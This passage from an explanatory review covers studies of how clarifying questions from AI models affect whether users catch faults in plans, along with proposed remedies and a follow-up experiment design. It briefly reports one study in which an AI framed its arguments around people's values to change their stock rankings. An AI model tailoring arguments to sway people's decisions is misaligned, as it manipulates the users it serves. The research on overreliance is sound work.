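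People who had answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, and saw less need to double-check the plans. Their ratings of trust in the assistant weren't significantly different, but when asked directly, 81% of them agreed that the questions had made them trust the final answer more.

### Where people missed the faults

Some of the extra acceptance is a benefit of asking questions. The share of plans that people wanted to change to suit their personal preferences fell from 19% to 11%, presumably because the assistant had already met more of their wishes.

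The share of faulty plans that people asked to change fell by about 13 percentage points. Requests that named the fault account for about 8 of those points, and that 8-point drop could be due to chance. Comparing the two groups therefore gives only weak evidence that questions made people miss more faults. The evidence is stronger when faults in matters the assistant had asked about are separated from the other faults.

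| | No questions | Fault in a matter the assistant asked about | Fault in a matter it didn't ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole plan | 39% | 60% | 43% |
| Kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the fault | 38% | 23% | 37% |
| Said later that they had noticed it | 50% | 37% | 43% |

When the fault involved something the assistant hadn't asked about, people who had answered questions named it about as often as those who had answered none, even though they spent about a third less time reviewing. The questions seem to have made people less careful when checking what they had been asked about, but hardly affected how carefully they checked the rest.

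People didn't always act on the faults they noticed. Participants kept 24% of the faulty paragraphs in which they later said they had noticed the problem, and 90% of those in which they said they had only suspected one. They answered this question after the faults had been explained to them, so some may have overstated what they had noticed.

Two in three plans contained a fault, far more than most people would tolerate from a real assistant. If only 5 in 100 were faulty and the acceptance rates stayed the same, asking questions would lead to about 14 fewer requests to change a correct plan for every 100 plans, and less than one extra faulty plan accepted. That would be worthwhile for a dinner booking but not for a drug dose. Those rates might change, though, because people who rarely see a fault may check even less. The participants also had nothing at stake and were working from someone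 else's requirements, which are easier to overlook than one's own.

### Two explanations

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that answering a question makes the matter feel settled. In conversation, people ask, answer and acknowledge until they understand each other well enough to move on, a process called grounding. A user who has told the assistant they will install the lock themselves may feel that the installation is dealt with, even though the assistant asked only who would do it, not when.

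The other explanation is that people read a plan less closely when it fits their stated preference, because it looks like a considered response to their needs.

The data can't separate these explanations, because the plan always followed the participant's answers. On matters the assistant didn't ask about, the random choice must sometimes have matched what the participant wanted, but the researchers hadn't collected those preferences.

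The researchers think both explanations apply. After answering questions, people reported that they had fewer requirements to keep track of and felt less need to double-check. This suggests that they felt the task was settled, more than that they liked particular paragraphs. Familiarity may also explain some of the faster reading, since people had already thought about two of the three matters.

Other research suggests that tailoring an answer can change decisions without raising trust. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 people rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and rank them again. When the AI framed its arguments around the person's circumstances and values, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. Ratings of the AI's trustworthiness didn't detectably change. However, reconsidering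 a ranking of three reasonable investments is different from failing to notice that an answer breaks a requirement.

### What an open question might do

Nobody in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues answered an open question, so it doesn't show that menus cause people to check less. Answering any question might have the same effect.

There are good reasons to expect less harm from an open question. Someone asked "How would you like to handle the installation?" might type, "I'll do it myself, but it has to be in by Friday." Typing the deadline, which clicking an option wouldn't require, brings it to mind just before the plan arrives and reminds the assistant of it. The user can then compare the plan with an expectation they have put into words.

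But an open question could also make the problem worse. If people check less because they feel understood, a plan that repeats their phrases may strengthen that feeling. A typed reply can also cover several matters at once, which might then all seem settled. Typing also leaves people with less patience for checking. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports that participants checked less in the second half of a session, partly because they were tired, while their trust grew.

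The closest evidence on typed answers comes from a study of a planning feature for Microsoft Excel. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) had 24 people do one spreadsheet task with an agent that asked questions and proposed a plan, and another with an agent that started work immediately. People answered 88 of the 99 questions by typing in the chat. They then spent an average of 1.4 turns correcting the spreadsheet, compared with 2.2 when the agent started immediately, and only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan. The finished spreadsheets were similar.

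Kumar and colleagues mention automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without enough scrutiny, as a possible influence. But people may have made fewer corrections because they had already said what they wanted, having given 44% of their requirements in reply to questions. The plan may also have contributed to the drop in corrections. The researchers planted no errors, so the study can't show whether people would have missed any. Still, people evidently make fewer corrections after typing their answers too.

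Getting people to do more work doesn't necessarily improve their judgement. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people who used agents for tasks such as booking flights. Taking part in the planning and execution was mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions. It didn't make them better at trusting the result only when it was right, possibly because plausible plans misled them.

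### Design questions for programmers

Questions can also help people understand the result. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that asks programmers yes/no questions about the design of a feature before an agent writes the code. A programmer working on software for academic conferences might see "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?", with reasons for both answers and links to the relevant code. They could click "yes" and add an optional comment that reviewers shouldn't see the authors' names either. Aporia keeps the answers in an editable list called the Decision Bank and writes tests to check that the code follows them.

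Fourteen programmers built one feature with Aporia and another with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which asked questions only occasionally. Without looking at the code, they then described how each feature behaved. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described didn't match the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. For example, one participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, although the code let them open the papers. Participants described about 11 rules per feature, so they made about one mistake for every two features with Aporia and slightly more than one per feature with Claude Code.

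The questions may not fully explain the result. Participants rated the Decision Bank as Aporia's most useful part, and several used it to review their decisions. The study also doesn't show that yes/no questions work better than open ones. Early prototypes made people write out every answer, and the designers added yes/no buttons after pilot tests because clicking took less mental effort than writing. The buttons didn't always make people think, as one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions.

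These results are compatible with those of Zheng and colleagues. Aporia's questions were about the rules the code had to follow, so users had to think about those rules to answer. The smart lock questions were about who would install it, while the fault concerned the deadline. A question that makes the user think about the requirement may improve checking, whether it is open or multiple-choice.

### Proposed remedies

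Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant show which requirements it has checked and which parts of its answer rest on assumptions. They warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make people check it even less.

They also suggest that the assistant check its work more thoroughly on matters it has asked about, where users are least likely to catch a fault. This looks like the most promising remedy because it takes no effort from the user, and current models can easily compare a two-week delivery with a one-week deadline. With the shortened report, the assistant could tell the user, "This fits on one page, but I had to drop the risk table."

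Their third suggestion is cognitive forcing, making people stop and think before they can continue. For example, the assistant could ask the user to compare the plan with their requirements before accepting it. The evidence is mixed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, some did both, and some did neither.

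People who identified an assumption accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than people who considered a failed step but not significantly fewer than people who did neither exercise. When the researchers accounted for differences between people and tasks, people who identified an assumption had lower odds of judging the work correctly than people who did neither. The assumption exercise was a multiple-choice question with a free-text option, so people could have clicked through it without much thought.

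### An experiment on question format

To find out whether the question format matters, researchers could repeat the experiment by Zheng and colleagues with four randomly assigned groups. The first would get no questions, the second would get the original menus, the third would get the same menus with a text box, and the fourth would get open questions on the same topics.

Typed replies might lead to better plans, so the researchers would have to keep the plans comparable. They could match each reply to the closest prepared paragraph, plant the same faults in every group's plans, and record the replies that no paragraph fits. Some plans would miss a deadline the person had typed, which would show whether typing a requirement helps people notice when a plan violates it.

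A fifth group could help separate the two explanations. These participants would state their preferences in an unrelated survey a week earlier, then get a plan that matches those preferences without answering any questions from the assistant. If they missed as many faults as people who had used the menus, the plan's fit would be enough to explain the effect. If they missed no more than people who got a plan with random preferences, answering the questions would be the more likely cause.

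Most of the plans should be correct, as they would be with a useful assistant. If each participant were shown one fault in something the questions covered, the researchers would need about 310 people per group to detect a rise from 23% to 33% in the share who name it. They should report the share who name the fault separately from how many plans people accept, because someone who gets what they asked for has less reason to request changes, even after checking every line.
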